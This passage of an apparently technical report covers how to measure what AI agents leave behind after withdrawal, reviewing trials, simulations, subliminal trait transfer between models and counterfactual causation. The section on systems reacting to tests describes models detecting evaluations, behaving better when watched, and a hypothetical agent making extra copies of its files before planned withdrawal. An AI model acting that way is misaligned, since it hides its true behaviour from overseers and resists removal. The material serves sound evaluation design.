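Data from elsewhere can fill the gap, but the comparison is less reliable. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu et al. (2026) had 243 people bargain in groups with three kinds of AI assistant. Their comparison group without AI came from an earlier study of 216 people on the same platform with the same incentives, and they advise caution when comparing the two studies. A withdrawal trial that used last year's outage rates would have the same problem, because hardware and workloads change between years and randomization doesn't balance those changes. An operator who wants to know about retained influence therefore has to set aside some companies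 before the first deployment.

### Agents that share an environment

The three steps assume that a company's outcome depends only on its own assignment. Suppose the trial instead randomizes individual servers, and all the servers at a company load scripts from one shared library. If an agent on one server puts a faulty script in the library, servers with a running agent, a withdrawn agent or no agent will all fail at the same rate. The estimated retained influence would then be zero, even though the leftovers were causing outages throughout the company.

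The remedy is to randomize whole environments, in this case companies, so that everything connected to a withdrawn agent gets the same treatment. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing the unit of randomization to match how units affect each other. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) also assigns treatments by cluster, in a setting where effects spread between units and over time. If agents at different companies exchange messages or share a memory service, a single company is too small a cluster.

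Larger clusters mean fewer independent observations. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave copies of one language model short private briefs. In some runs, eight copies then discussed a budget for 30 rounds. All the copies answered a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five personality scores, the answers shifted by about 0.92 more in copies that had talked than in copies with the same briefs and no discussion. Copies that spent the same number of steps writing alone showed about three quarters of this extra shift, so talking to others accounts for only part of it. The researchers conclude that each group of interacting copies counts as one observation. Treating the eight copies as independent would overstate the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

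If the 200 deployments in each group of our trial came from 25 companies with eight agents each, and the same factor applied, each group would be as informative as about 105 independent deployments. The interval for retained influence would widen to between 0.07 and 0.33, and the interval for the withdrawal effect would include zero.

### Withdrawals that do not take hold

A randomized withdrawal experiment assigns instructions to withdraw information, but those instructions can fail to remove it. Yao and colleagues found that when an operator deleted only an agent's persistent record of a piece of information, the agent leaked it exactly as often as before, because other copies survived.

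The environment can also hold information that looks like the agent's own memory. Déletang and colleagues trained two agents to find a reward at the left or right end of a maze, with a sign at the entrance showing which. Both almost always succeeded, although one had no internal memory. That agent walked along the wall on the correct side and used its position to determine where to turn, so wiping the internal memory of an agent like this would not remove the information it relies on. When the researchers pushed the agents across to the other wall, the one with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, but the one without succeeded in only about 11% of runs after one sign and under 1% after the other.

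Suppose a scheduled job restarts the agent overnight at a fifth of the companies assigned to withdrawal. The trial then measures the effect of attempting withdrawal. The analyst should keep every company in its assigned group, including any that removed the agent ahead of schedule. The companies where the agent restarted may be the ones with the most complicated server setups, and dropping them would undo the balance created by random assignment.

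We can still estimate the effect of successful withdrawals if we also assume that the order changes nothing at companies where it fails. The order's 10-point effect then comes entirely from the 80% of companies where it worked, so withdrawal lowered the outage rate there by 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 points. An operator deciding whether to issue the same order again needs the 10-point figure if future orders will fail equally often, while an engineer improving the shutdown procedure would find the 12.5-point figure more useful.

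The never-deployed group needs checking too, because staff at those companies may start using a similar agent without permission. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this as a threat to trials of AI systems. The supplier may also update the model during the study, so the guidelines recommend fixing its version throughout.

### Systems that react to being tested

An agent may behave differently because it is in a trial. Randomization does not prevent this, since the agents in the withdrawn and kept groups can all behave better than usual. The trial would then correctly measure the retained influence of agents that expect someone to be watching, which might be far lower than that of the same agents in ordinary use. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves more generally that if a system can respond to signals that accompany a test, then systems that behave differently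 elsewhere can produce identical test results.

Language models are fairly good at detecting such signals. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

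A model can recognize that it is being tested without changing its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another study in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Recognizing a test may therefore have little effect on how many current systems behave, but experimenters still have to check for that effect in each trial.

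Concealment is the main remedy. The agent should not be able to tell that it is in a trial, so real companies doing their normal work are better settings than staged tasks. It also should not learn its assignment in advance. An agent that finds its name on a list of planned withdrawals could tidy up its files or make extra copies of them, while agents in the kept group would have no reason to do either. The experimenters can prevent this by waiting until the withdrawal date to randomly assign agents to be withdrawn or kept, so that no list exists earlier. They can't hide a withdrawal from the staff who worked with the agent, but they can hide it from the people who decide which incidents count as outages.

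Experimenters could check whether concealment worked by using a method from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The developer compared how often its model Beam mentioned being tested during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests where a user tried to trick the model into breaking its rules. A low rate is only weak evidence that concealment worked. Li and colleagues point out that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet their behavior doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them.

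### Follow-up that ends too early

Suppose the agent wrote a script that renews a security certificate once a year, and the script has a bug. A trial that counts outages for six months after withdrawal will record no effect from the bug. The estimate is correct for those six months, but it does not capture all of the agent's retained influence.

Xu and colleagues' standard for removing information from an AI system requires the operator to choose test times before judging a removal, including times after later interactions and updates. The removal must pass at every one. A withdrawal trial can likewise report retained influence at several dates. The last date should come after the longest cycle the agent could have affected, such as a yearly renewal or a restoration from an old backup.

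Longer follow-up can distort the estimate of retained influence, because some never-deployed companies may eventually adopt a similar agent. If a quarter of them do and their outage rate reaches 70%, the same as that of companies that keep an agent, the never-deployed group's rate rises from 40% to 47.5% and the estimate falls from 20 points to 12.5.

### Transfer to other settings

A trial estimates an average for the companies, agent version and period it covered. If retained influence is 10 points at small companies and 30 at large ones, a trial with equal numbers of each would estimate an average of 20. In an industry where 80% of companies are large, the average would be 26. An analyst can reweight the results in this way when the trial reports the two groups separately and size is the only difference that matters, but cannot do so for a kind of company the trial left out.

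Many results about coding agents come from either huge company codebases or public tests on a single small project. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, treats transfer between the two, in either direction, as an assumption that needs testing. Results may also fail to transfer between withdrawal dates. An agent that ran for one month has had less time to write scripts than one that ran for two years, so a trial of one-month deployments provides little evidence about what longer ones leave behind.

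### Switching one system on and off

When there are few environments to randomize, an experimenter may prefer a switchback experiment, which repeatedly switches the agent on and off within one environment. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the design to studies from around 1940 that alternated the diets of dairy cows and measured their milk. Comparing each cow with itself removes the differences between cows. Online marketplaces now use switchbacks to test prices and matching rules, partly because giving everyone in a market the same treatment at once avoids interference between users.

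The design needs the effects of one period to fade before the experimenter measures the next. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) observes that many authors assume there is no carryover. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) allows carryover but requires the experimenter to specify correctly how long it lasts. Hu and Wager let it last indefinitely, provided it shrinks at a steady minimum rate. With a "mixing time" of ten days, at most 5% of a difference between two states of the system remains after 30 days. They recommend discarding the data from a "burn-in" period after each switch. They also say their assumption rules out early actions whose effects accumulate or persist.

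Retained influence is an effect that persists after an agent is switched off. Suppose a company has 40 failed jobs a week before it deploys an agent, 70 while the agent runs, and 60 whenever the agent is switched off, because a bad setting stays in place. A switchback experiment compares the weeks with the agent on and off and finds a difference of 10. An experimenter who assumes that earlier effects have worn off has already assumed that retained influence is zero, and will take 10 to be the agent's entire influence when it is really 30. Discarding the first weeks after each switch does not correct this error, because the later weeks with the agent off also have 60 failures.

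The 10 is still a fair estimate of the withdrawal effect at this company. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) uses similar reasoning to compare two programs on a computer that each run leaves in a different state. Its method assumes that the leftover state shifts both programs' results equally, so the difference between them is unaffected. The switching itself can't reveal the baseline of 40 failures. The weeks before deployment show it, but comparing them with later weeks is an ordinary before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the difference.

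Experimenters can also test for carryover by checking whether weeks with the agent off differ depending on how recently it was on. Such tests can detect an influence that fades during the experiment, but not a setting that the agent changed in its first week and nobody has touched since, because that setting affects all the later weeks alike. The carryover test in *Randomization Tests* also assumes that outcomes do not respond to future assignments. An agent that expects to lose its access next week might violate this assumption.

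People can also carry over what they learned from an earlier assistant. In the bargaining study by Zhu et al., each participant used all three kinds of assistant in turn. The researchers warn that someone who watched an autonomous assistant trade boldly might copy its strategy in later games, and they suggest giving each person only one kind in future studies.

Switching also yields less information than one would expect from the volume of data. A company that switches weekly for a year and records failures every hour collects more than 8,700 readings but makes only 52 random assignments, and the precision of the estimate depends largely on the number of assignments.

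### One system with many copies

All 600 companies in the running example use, or could have used, the same AI model. The trial's sample size is still larger than one, because its units are deployments and its average describes what this model leaves behind across the environments where companies might use it. A flaw that every copy shares is part of the effect being measured, so it doesn't make the companies dependent on one another. Estimating how retained influence varies between models would require trials of several models.

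The 600 companies may be the whole population or a sample from a larger one. In Neyman's approach, their potential outcomes are fixed and only the assignment is random, so the result concerns those 600. Extending it to other companies requires either a random sample of companies or an argument that the others are similar.

Connected copies of an agent are not separate experimental units. If all the agents write to one shared memory, they form a single environment, and withdrawing half of them is not a trial of withdrawal. A common successor creates a less obvious connection. Suppose the developer trains the next model on transcripts from all 400 deployments and then supplies it to all 600 companies. Any habits the successor picked up from the old agent reach the never-deployed companies too, so comparing the companies can't detect them. To measure influence through training, the developer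 would have to train some successors with the old agent's transcripts and others without them. The units would then be training runs, and there would be few of them because training a large model is expensive.

Some AI systems have only one environment, such as a national power grid, so a trial can't assign 200 grids to each group. The operators could instead simulate many copies of the grid and randomly assign those to groups, starting each copy from the same state but with different random events. The population is then the set of possible runs of that simulated grid. Such a trial can include the settings and files that the AI leaves behind, but it will miss any influence that persists through the engineers' habits unless the simulator models those habits.

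## Withdrawal experiments and their results

Researchers have withdrawn AI from chatbot users, students, simulated online discussions and chains of language models. Most of these experiments measure only one of the three contrasts.

### Taking AI away from its users

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 people to stop for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for forbidden messages. The control group gave up AI for a day so that both groups had agreed to a similar request. This was meant to keep dropout similar and to discourage people from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

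Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations, and slightly more social support. The researchers found no significant effect on emotional state, general well-being or working hours. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the ban they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT.

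The trial measured a withdrawal effect, because it compared people who kept using AI (apart from one day) with people who stopped. Everyone in the trial had used ChatGPT for at least a month, so there was no never-exposed group and the trial can't measure retained influence. The drop in loneliness was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. That would make sense if the effects of use build up over time, but the trial didn't randomize how long people had used ChatGPT, and longer-term users may differ in other ways.

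Two weeks after the ban ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 standard deviations. Both groups were free to use AI again by then, so the follow-up measures the lasting effect of a two-week break, not a retained influence of AI. In the path notation used earlier, it compares (1, 0, 1) with (1, 1, 1). The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the control group, which may explain some of the difference in loneliness. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not significant.

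Dropout is the main weakness. About 86% of the 14-day group, who stood to earn a bonus of $80, completed the survey at the end of the ban, compared with 74% of the control group, who stood to earn about $6. By a rough estimate, the effect would disappear if loneliness had fallen about 0.4 standard deviations more among the controls who dropped out than among those who stayed, and if the dropouts in the 14-day group were typical of that group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data for dropout, but reweighting corrects only for measured differences.

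### Testing people after the help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants in total, each including a group that never had AI. In the first experiment, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 problems and lost it without warning for the last three, which were the test. The other group worked without AI throughout.

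| Experiment | Task | Solved after AI was removed | Solved by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| 2 | Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% |

The first result probably overstates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. After all exclusions, 185 of 191 people remained in the AI group and only 120 of 163 in the control group, so the AI group probably kept more people who struggled with fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a pretest taken without AI. Exclusion rates were then nearly equal, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

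The second experiment also addressed the possibility that losing the assistant was itself disruptive. Control participants had a sidebar with worked solutions they had already seen, and it also disappeared before the test. This makes the interruption more similar in the two groups, although losing the sidebar doesn't fully match losing an assistant that answers any question.

People who had lost the assistant also skipped more test problems, although wrong answers carried no penalty. The skip rates were 20% versus 11% in the first experiment and 8% versus 1% in the third. In the second they were 10% versus 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

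Participants in the second experiment also reported how they had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the test problems, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. Because participants chose how to use the assistant, this difference doesn't show that asking for answers lowered their scores. The 37 non-users had practised without help, much like the control group, yet they scored 12 points higher. This suggests that they differed from other participants in some way that the pretest missed.

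*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with one of two GPT-4 tutors or with no AI. One tutor, GPT Base, resembled ordinary ChatGPT, while the other, GPT Tutor, had instructions designed to protect learning. Compared with students who had no AI, practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had access.

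The practice result is a total influence and the exam result is a retained influence. We can't subtract one from the other to get a withdrawal effect because they come from different tests. To measure that effect, some students would have had to keep their tutor during the exam.

A reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues makes the exam result less certain. The data contain 2,848 observations, but the experiment assigned whole classrooms to the three conditions, and there were only 44 classrooms. The GPT Base group's exam scores were 0.054 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, which the published analysis reports as statistically significant. The reanalysis corrects for the small and uneven set of classrooms and gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.124 to 0.015, which includes zero. The practice gains remain clear under the same corrections. For GPT Tutor, the exam difference was close to zero,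 with an interval of −0.042 to 0.033.

Liu and colleagues randomized individuals, so their experiments give better evidence of harm to unaided performance than the school study does. But they tested people immediately after removing the AI, and the school exam came minutes after practice, so neither study can show whether the harm lasts until the next day.

An AI's retained influence can be much larger on a specific kind of decision than on general performance. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report that, in the medical training experiment described earlier, people who had trained with the AI later made errors 26% of the time when working alone on the kind of case it had got wrong, compared with 1% for people who had trained without it. On new, ambiguous cases, those who had trained with the AI chose the answer consistent with its error 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others.

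### How long changed beliefs last

Corbett and Tangen, in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, recruited 375 people who strongly believed a popular misconception about psychology. A third of them discussed it with an AI that tried to correct it, a third read a textbook-style passage, and a third chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before the session, immediately afterwards, and again ten days and two months later. The researchers concluded that the corrective AI's advantage persisted at ten days but had "diminished by 2 months".

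Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with a single statistical model covering all 375 people. The table shows, in points, how much lower belief was after the corrective AI dialogue than in each of the other groups.

| Time after the session | Compared with neutral AI chat | Compared with the textbook passage |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 36.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten days | 29.6 | 12.9 |
| Two months | 20.8 | 8.2 |

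The advantage over neutral chat shrank by 15.8 points over the two months. Only 6.0 of those points came from people in the corrective group drifting back towards their old belief. The other 9.8, about 62%, came from the neutral group, whose members became less convinced although nobody had corrected them. Part of the neutral group's decline may be a statistical artefact, because the experiment targeted the misconception that each person had rated highest, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people rate again.

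The reanalysis found no clear change in the corrective group's advantage over the textbook readers. The advantage shrank by 1.6 points (interval −5.1 to 8.2), because the textbook readers drifted back by about as much as the corrective group. The interval is too wide to show that the advantage held steady.

Whether the corrective AI's effect persisted depends on the comparison. Its advantage over neutral chat shrank by 43%, but its advantage over a textbook did not detectably shrink, even though both comparisons use the same corrected participants. Dropout adds some uncertainty, since 80% of the neutral group returned after two months, compared with 88% of the corrective group and 92% of the textbook group. If the missing neutral participants still held strong beliefs, the neutral group's share of the change would be smaller than 62%.

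Neither comparison shows what would have happened to people who took part in no session. The neutral group also talked to an AI, so comparing the two AI groups isolates the lasting effect of the corrective content from any lasting effect of talking to an AI.

Studies of political persuasion give a rough idea of how quickly such effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), GPT-4o tried to persuade British adults of a position on a political issue through conversation, and between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) resurveyed 2,782 people about their attitudes five to ten months after a persuasive conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the effect of human persuaders was not.

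These results don't fit the steady fade described earlier. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 1% would remain after five months and 0.01% after ten, far too little to detect. The two studies used different conversations, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests the fade slows over time.

Lasting attitudes don't guarantee lasting changes in behavior either. In a further experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans*, an AI and professional fundraisers asked people to donate to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

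### A simulation with all three conditions

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated an online discussion of abortion among 200 people, each played by a language model. Each simulated person's starting opinion and readiness to change it were based on a real Reddit user's history. Most favoured abortion. The researchers added 80 AI agents that always argued against it, and either left them in for all 50 steps or removed them at step 10, 20 or 30. Other runs had no such agents, so the simulation covers cases where the agents were never deployed, were withdrawn, and were kept throughout.

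When the agents stayed throughout, the share of simulated people against abortion ended 12.5 percentage points higher than in the runs without agents. The lasting shift was about 1 point when the agents left at step 10 and 5.5 points when they left at step 30. If these figures are taken at face value, the total influence is 12.5 points and the retained influence is the lasting shift. The withdrawal effect is the difference between the two, which is about 11.5 points for removal at step 10 and 7 points for removal at step 30.

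But He and colleagues describe removal at step 30 as "statistically equivalent" to leaving the agents in. In a population of 200, the 7-point gap between those two conditions amounts to 14 people. If a gap that large is within the normal variation between runs, the smaller gap between removal at step 10 and removal at step 30 could also be due to chance. The researchers give no margins of error for the lasting shifts, so the finding that longer exposure produces a larger lasting shift is tentative.

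In a simulation, unlike a trial, researchers can restart the same population under every condition, remove the agents completely and lose nobody to dropout. This one shows that a shift in opinion can outlast its source when the members of a group keep responding to one another. It can't show how large the shift would be among real people, because the simulated people are language models and may be easier or harder to persuade. With the Reddit profiles, they matched their assigned starting opinions better, but still imperfectly. A step also has no fixed length in days, so "removed at step 30" doesn't translate into a deadline for a website that discovers such agents.

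### Traits that pass to a successor model

A withdrawn model can also influence its successors through training data. Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a model can pick up a trait from data even when no reader would find the trait there, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats more often than it did before training.

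The teacher takes no part in this test, so its effect on the student's answers is a retained influence. These experiments are a small-scale version of the design described earlier for measuring influence through training.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how long such a trait lasts. They trained a copy of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer owls and had it generate numbers. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy generate numbers for the next, and continued for ten generations. They did this with three separate teachers and gave every model 20 prompts asking it to choose an animal.

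The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. The decline slowed over time, as in the persuasion studies. From the first generation to the fifth, each generation's rate was about 86% of the previous one's, and after that it was about 93%. Ten generations are too few to tell whether the rate eventually reaches zero.

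The result also depended on whether the researchers used the model's default system prompt, a standard instruction placed before each conversation. All the students had trained with this prompt. Without it, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. When the researchers added this difference to an untrained copy of the model, the copy mentioned owls in about 19% of answers, even without the prompt. An auditor who tested the students only without the prompt would have concluded that the trait was gone.

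A test that measures only the teacher's own trait, such as a preference for the colour emerald, can also miss part of what the student inherited. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's trait often made related traits more likely in the student too.

Researchers disagree about how far these results extend to other training methods. Most experiments on openly available models have used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of changing all its weights. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. At one add-on size, students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt they had trained with, but in 12.9% with no prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Nief and colleagues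 conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way for traits to spread. However, the original experiments found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

Transfer also depends on how the two models are related. In the original experiments, the trait passed on only if the teacher and student came from the same base model or from models that behaved very similarly. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern when the student never saw the other model's writing and learned only from scores that this "judge" model gave to its answers. The student could still pick up the judge's hidden trait, but the researchers detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model. A developer that replaces an old agent with a model from another family may therefore face less of this risk, although Vo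 and colleagues cite a study in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different kinds of model.

All these experiments planted a strong, simple trait and trained the student on data from one source. A commercial successor would usually learn from many sources, and it is not yet known whether hidden traits survive that mixing.

### Averages and individual cases

Together, the studies indicate that AI can have measurable average effects after it is withdrawn, lasting minutes in the tests of unaided problem-solving and months in some of the studies of belief. Each average was measured in a particular population. Zhao and colleagues studied people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and heavy users who would have refused might have responded differently. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed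 the numbers-only filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, so little of its data passed the filter and the trait died out. The 21.1% figure therefore describes three selected chains and does not predict what another model would pass on.

We also can't tell from the averages whose outcomes the AI changed. In the second fractions experiment, people who had lost their assistant failed 29% of the test problems and people who never had one failed 23%. Someone who had the assistant and then failed a problem might have failed it anyway. Similarly, the model that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers after training had already named them in 8.9% before training, so it might have given any particular "wolf" answer without the teacher.

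## Why experimental data leave the single case undecided

In the running example, 60% of companies that deployed a maintenance agent and then withdrew it had a serious outage in the following six months, compared with 40% of companies that never deployed one. If one company withdrew its agent and then had an outage, would it have had an outage in those six months if it had never deployed the agent?

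For all such companies together, the corresponding quantity is the probability of necessity, the share that would have escaped an outage without the agent:

P(Y(never) = 0 | deployed and withdrawn, Y = 1)

Here Y is 1 for an outage and 0 for none. The trial described earlier does not determine that share. It therefore can't determine every company's answer, because counting those answers would give the share.

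### Four response types

A company either has an outage or doesn't under each of the two conditions, so there are four possible response types. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces this classification to a 1986 paper by the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins. Two of the names below are theirs, and the other two, "caused" and "prevented", are short for their terms "susceptible-causative" and "susceptible-preventive".

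| Response type | Never deployed | Deployed, then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Caused | No outage | Outage |
| Doomed | Outage | Outage |
| Immune | No outage | No outage |
| Prevented | Outage | No outage |

An outage after withdrawal rules out the immune and prevented types, so the question about our company is whether it is caused or doomed.

The agent may still have played a part in a "doomed" company's outage. In an earlier example, the agent chose a bad timeout setting that the company's own engineers would also have chosen, which makes that company doomed. A company is also doomed if the agent's leftovers brought its outage forward from June to February and both months fall within the six-month period. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out that courts also count something as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later. To apply that standard, we would have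 to record when each outage happened as well as whether it happened.

The four types also assume that each company has a definite outcome under each condition. Greenland and Robins (2009) note in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* that this is a simplification, and that a unit could instead have a probability of the outcome under each condition. This simplification makes the question easier to answer, but experiments still can't answer it.

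### Two populations with the same results

Here are two populations of companies with different mixes of the four types:

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Caused | 20% | 60% |
| Doomed | 40% | 0% |
| Immune | 40% | 0% |
| Prevented | 0% | 40% |
| Outages if never deployed (doomed + prevented) | 40% | 40% |
| Outages after withdrawal (caused + doomed) | 60% | 60% |

In population A, 20 of every 60 companies with an outage after withdrawal are of the caused type, so the probability of necessity is 1/3. In population B, all 60 are of the caused type, so the probability is 1.

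A simple mechanism could produce population B. Suppose the agent installs a new disk driver at every company, and the driver stays in place after the agent is gone. In population B, the disks crash only with the new driver at 60% of companies and only with the old one at the other 40%, so the agent changes the outcome at every company. In population A, the new driver causes crashes at 20% of companies, another 40% have faulty power supplies that fail with either driver, and the remaining 40% have no problem.

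In both populations, with 200 companies in each group, we would expect 120 outages in the group where the agent was withdrawn and 80 in the group where it was never deployed. In population A, about 40 of the 120 outages would not have happened if the agent had never been deployed. In population B, none of the 120 would have happened, and what the agent left behind would also have prevented all 80 outages in the never-deployed group.

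A larger trial of the same kind would not distinguish population A from population B. If the trial draws companies at random from a large population, each company in the withdrawn group has a 60% chance of an outage and each company in the never-deployed group has a 40% chance, whether the population is A or B. Every possible set of results is therefore equally likely under A and B, so even a trial of a million companies would only measure the two rates more precisely. Adding the group that kept its agents would not help either, because a 70% outage rate in that group is compatible with both populations.

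The two rates alone don't determine the chance that the agent made the difference. Outages are 20 points more common after withdrawal, and dividing that excess by the total rate of 60 percent gives one third. This happens to be the right answer in population A, but it is wrong by a factor of three in population B. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes a common fallacy of this kind, in which people mistake the excess rate among exposed people, as a fraction of their total rate, for the probability that the exposure caused one person's disease.

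The difference could decide a lawsuit. Pearl's *Probabilities of causation* starts from the common legal standard that a plaintiff should win only if the defendant's action was "more probable than not" the cause of the damage. If companies sued the agent's supplier over their outages, a probability of 1 would meet that standard and a probability of 1/3 would not, though both are consistent with the same trial results.

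### An average effect of zero

If the trial finds outages at 50% of companies in both groups, half the companies may be doomed and half immune, in which case the agent made no difference to any of them. It could also be that half are of the caused type and half of the prevented type, in which case the agent changed the outcome at every company.

Two models show how this can happen. For each company, let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 1 or 0, and let X be 1 if the company deployed and withdrew an agent and 0 if it never deployed one.

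No effect on anyone: Y = U

An effect on everyone: Y = U if X = 1, and Y = 1 − U if X = 0

Reversing the result of a fair coin flip still gives heads half the time, so the outage rate is 50% in both groups under either model. Bareinboim and colleagues use the same construction for a patient who took a treatment and died. The probability that the patient would have survived without the treatment is 0 in one model and 1 in the other.

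An average retained influence of zero is therefore compatible both with an agent that had no lasting effect and with one that caused every outage in the withdrawn group. The insurer from the start of this report could ignore the difference, because the expected number of claims is the same, but a company that had an outage might care a great deal whether the agent caused it.

### The general argument

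The same reasoning applies to any yes-or-no outcome and any randomized comparison of two conditions. It has four steps.

1. Each company reveals only one of its two potential outcomes.
2. A large randomized trial determines how common outages are under each condition, but it doesn't show which outcomes belong together in the same company.
3. Different mixes of response types can produce the same two rates. Take equal shares of companies out of the doomed and immune types, and add the same share to each of the caused and prevented types. The rate after withdrawal is caused plus doomed, so the gain and the loss cancel. The rate without deployment is doomed plus prevented, and they cancel there too. Moving 40 points in this way turns population A into population B, and moving fewer gives populations in between.
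4. The probability of necessity is the caused share divided by the sum of the caused and doomed shares. The trial determines the sum, which is 60% here, but not how it divides between the two.

The first step is the fundamental problem of causal inference mentioned earlier, that nobody can observe a treatment's effect on one unit. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) emphasizes the word "observe" because we may still be able to infer the effect. If a fourth grader spends a year in a new arithmetic program, nobody will ever see the score the same child would have got in the standard one. But someone who flicks a light switch and sees the light come on can be fairly sure that it would otherwise have stayed off. That confidence depends on an assumption about how the light behaves, and it would weaken if the light had been flickering on its own.

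Holland distinguished two ways around the problem. The "scientific solution" assumes that a unit stays the same over time, or that two units are alike, so that one observation can stand in for another. The "statistical solution" estimates an average effect over many units. A randomized withdrawal trial uses the statistical solution, so it estimates an average rather than answering the question about our company.

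### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved the Causal Hierarchy Theorem for structural causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no feedback loops. In almost all of these models, knowing every answer on one level of Pearl's ladder, such as the results of every possible experiment, is not enough to determine every answer on the level above.

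"Almost all" here means that a model picked at random, using any smooth probability distribution over the possible models, has zero probability of being one in which experiments settle every counterfactual question. Similarly, a dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point on a board.

For a single yes-or-no outcome, the shares of the four response types add up to 100%, so each possible population is a point inside a tetrahedron or on its surface, with one corner for each type. A trial determines all four shares only if the outcome's rate is exactly 0% or 100% in one of the groups, because otherwise there is something to move in step 3. Those populations lie along four of the tetrahedron's six edges, which have no volume.

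The exceptions may be more common in practice than that suggests, because engineers don't pick their systems at random. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which a coin toss sets X and Y copies X. In a trial, the outcome would occur in 100% of one group and 0% of the other, which would reveal every unit's type. Many devices and programs are meant to work like this.

An outcome can also be defined so that it can't happen without the agent. If we count only crashes that happen while a server runs a script the agent wrote, the rate among companies that never deployed the agent must be zero, and every such crash is of the caused type. But the company still doesn't know whether it would have had a different outage without the agent.

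The theorem doesn't establish how much uncertainty remains, and sometimes little does. If outages struck 60% of companies after withdrawal and only 1% of those that never deployed an agent, at most one in 60 of the outages after withdrawal could have happened anyway. The theorem also doesn't apply to every counterfactual quantity. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, say that no randomized experiment can measure the share of units of the caused type, but that specially designed experiments can measure certain other counterfactual quantities.

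Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result, because researchers can combine data with assumptions about the mechanism. But they note that without such assumptions, no amount of data, computing time or memory is enough. Even a more capable analyst, human or AI, could not extract the difference between populations A and B from the trial results, because the results don't contain it.

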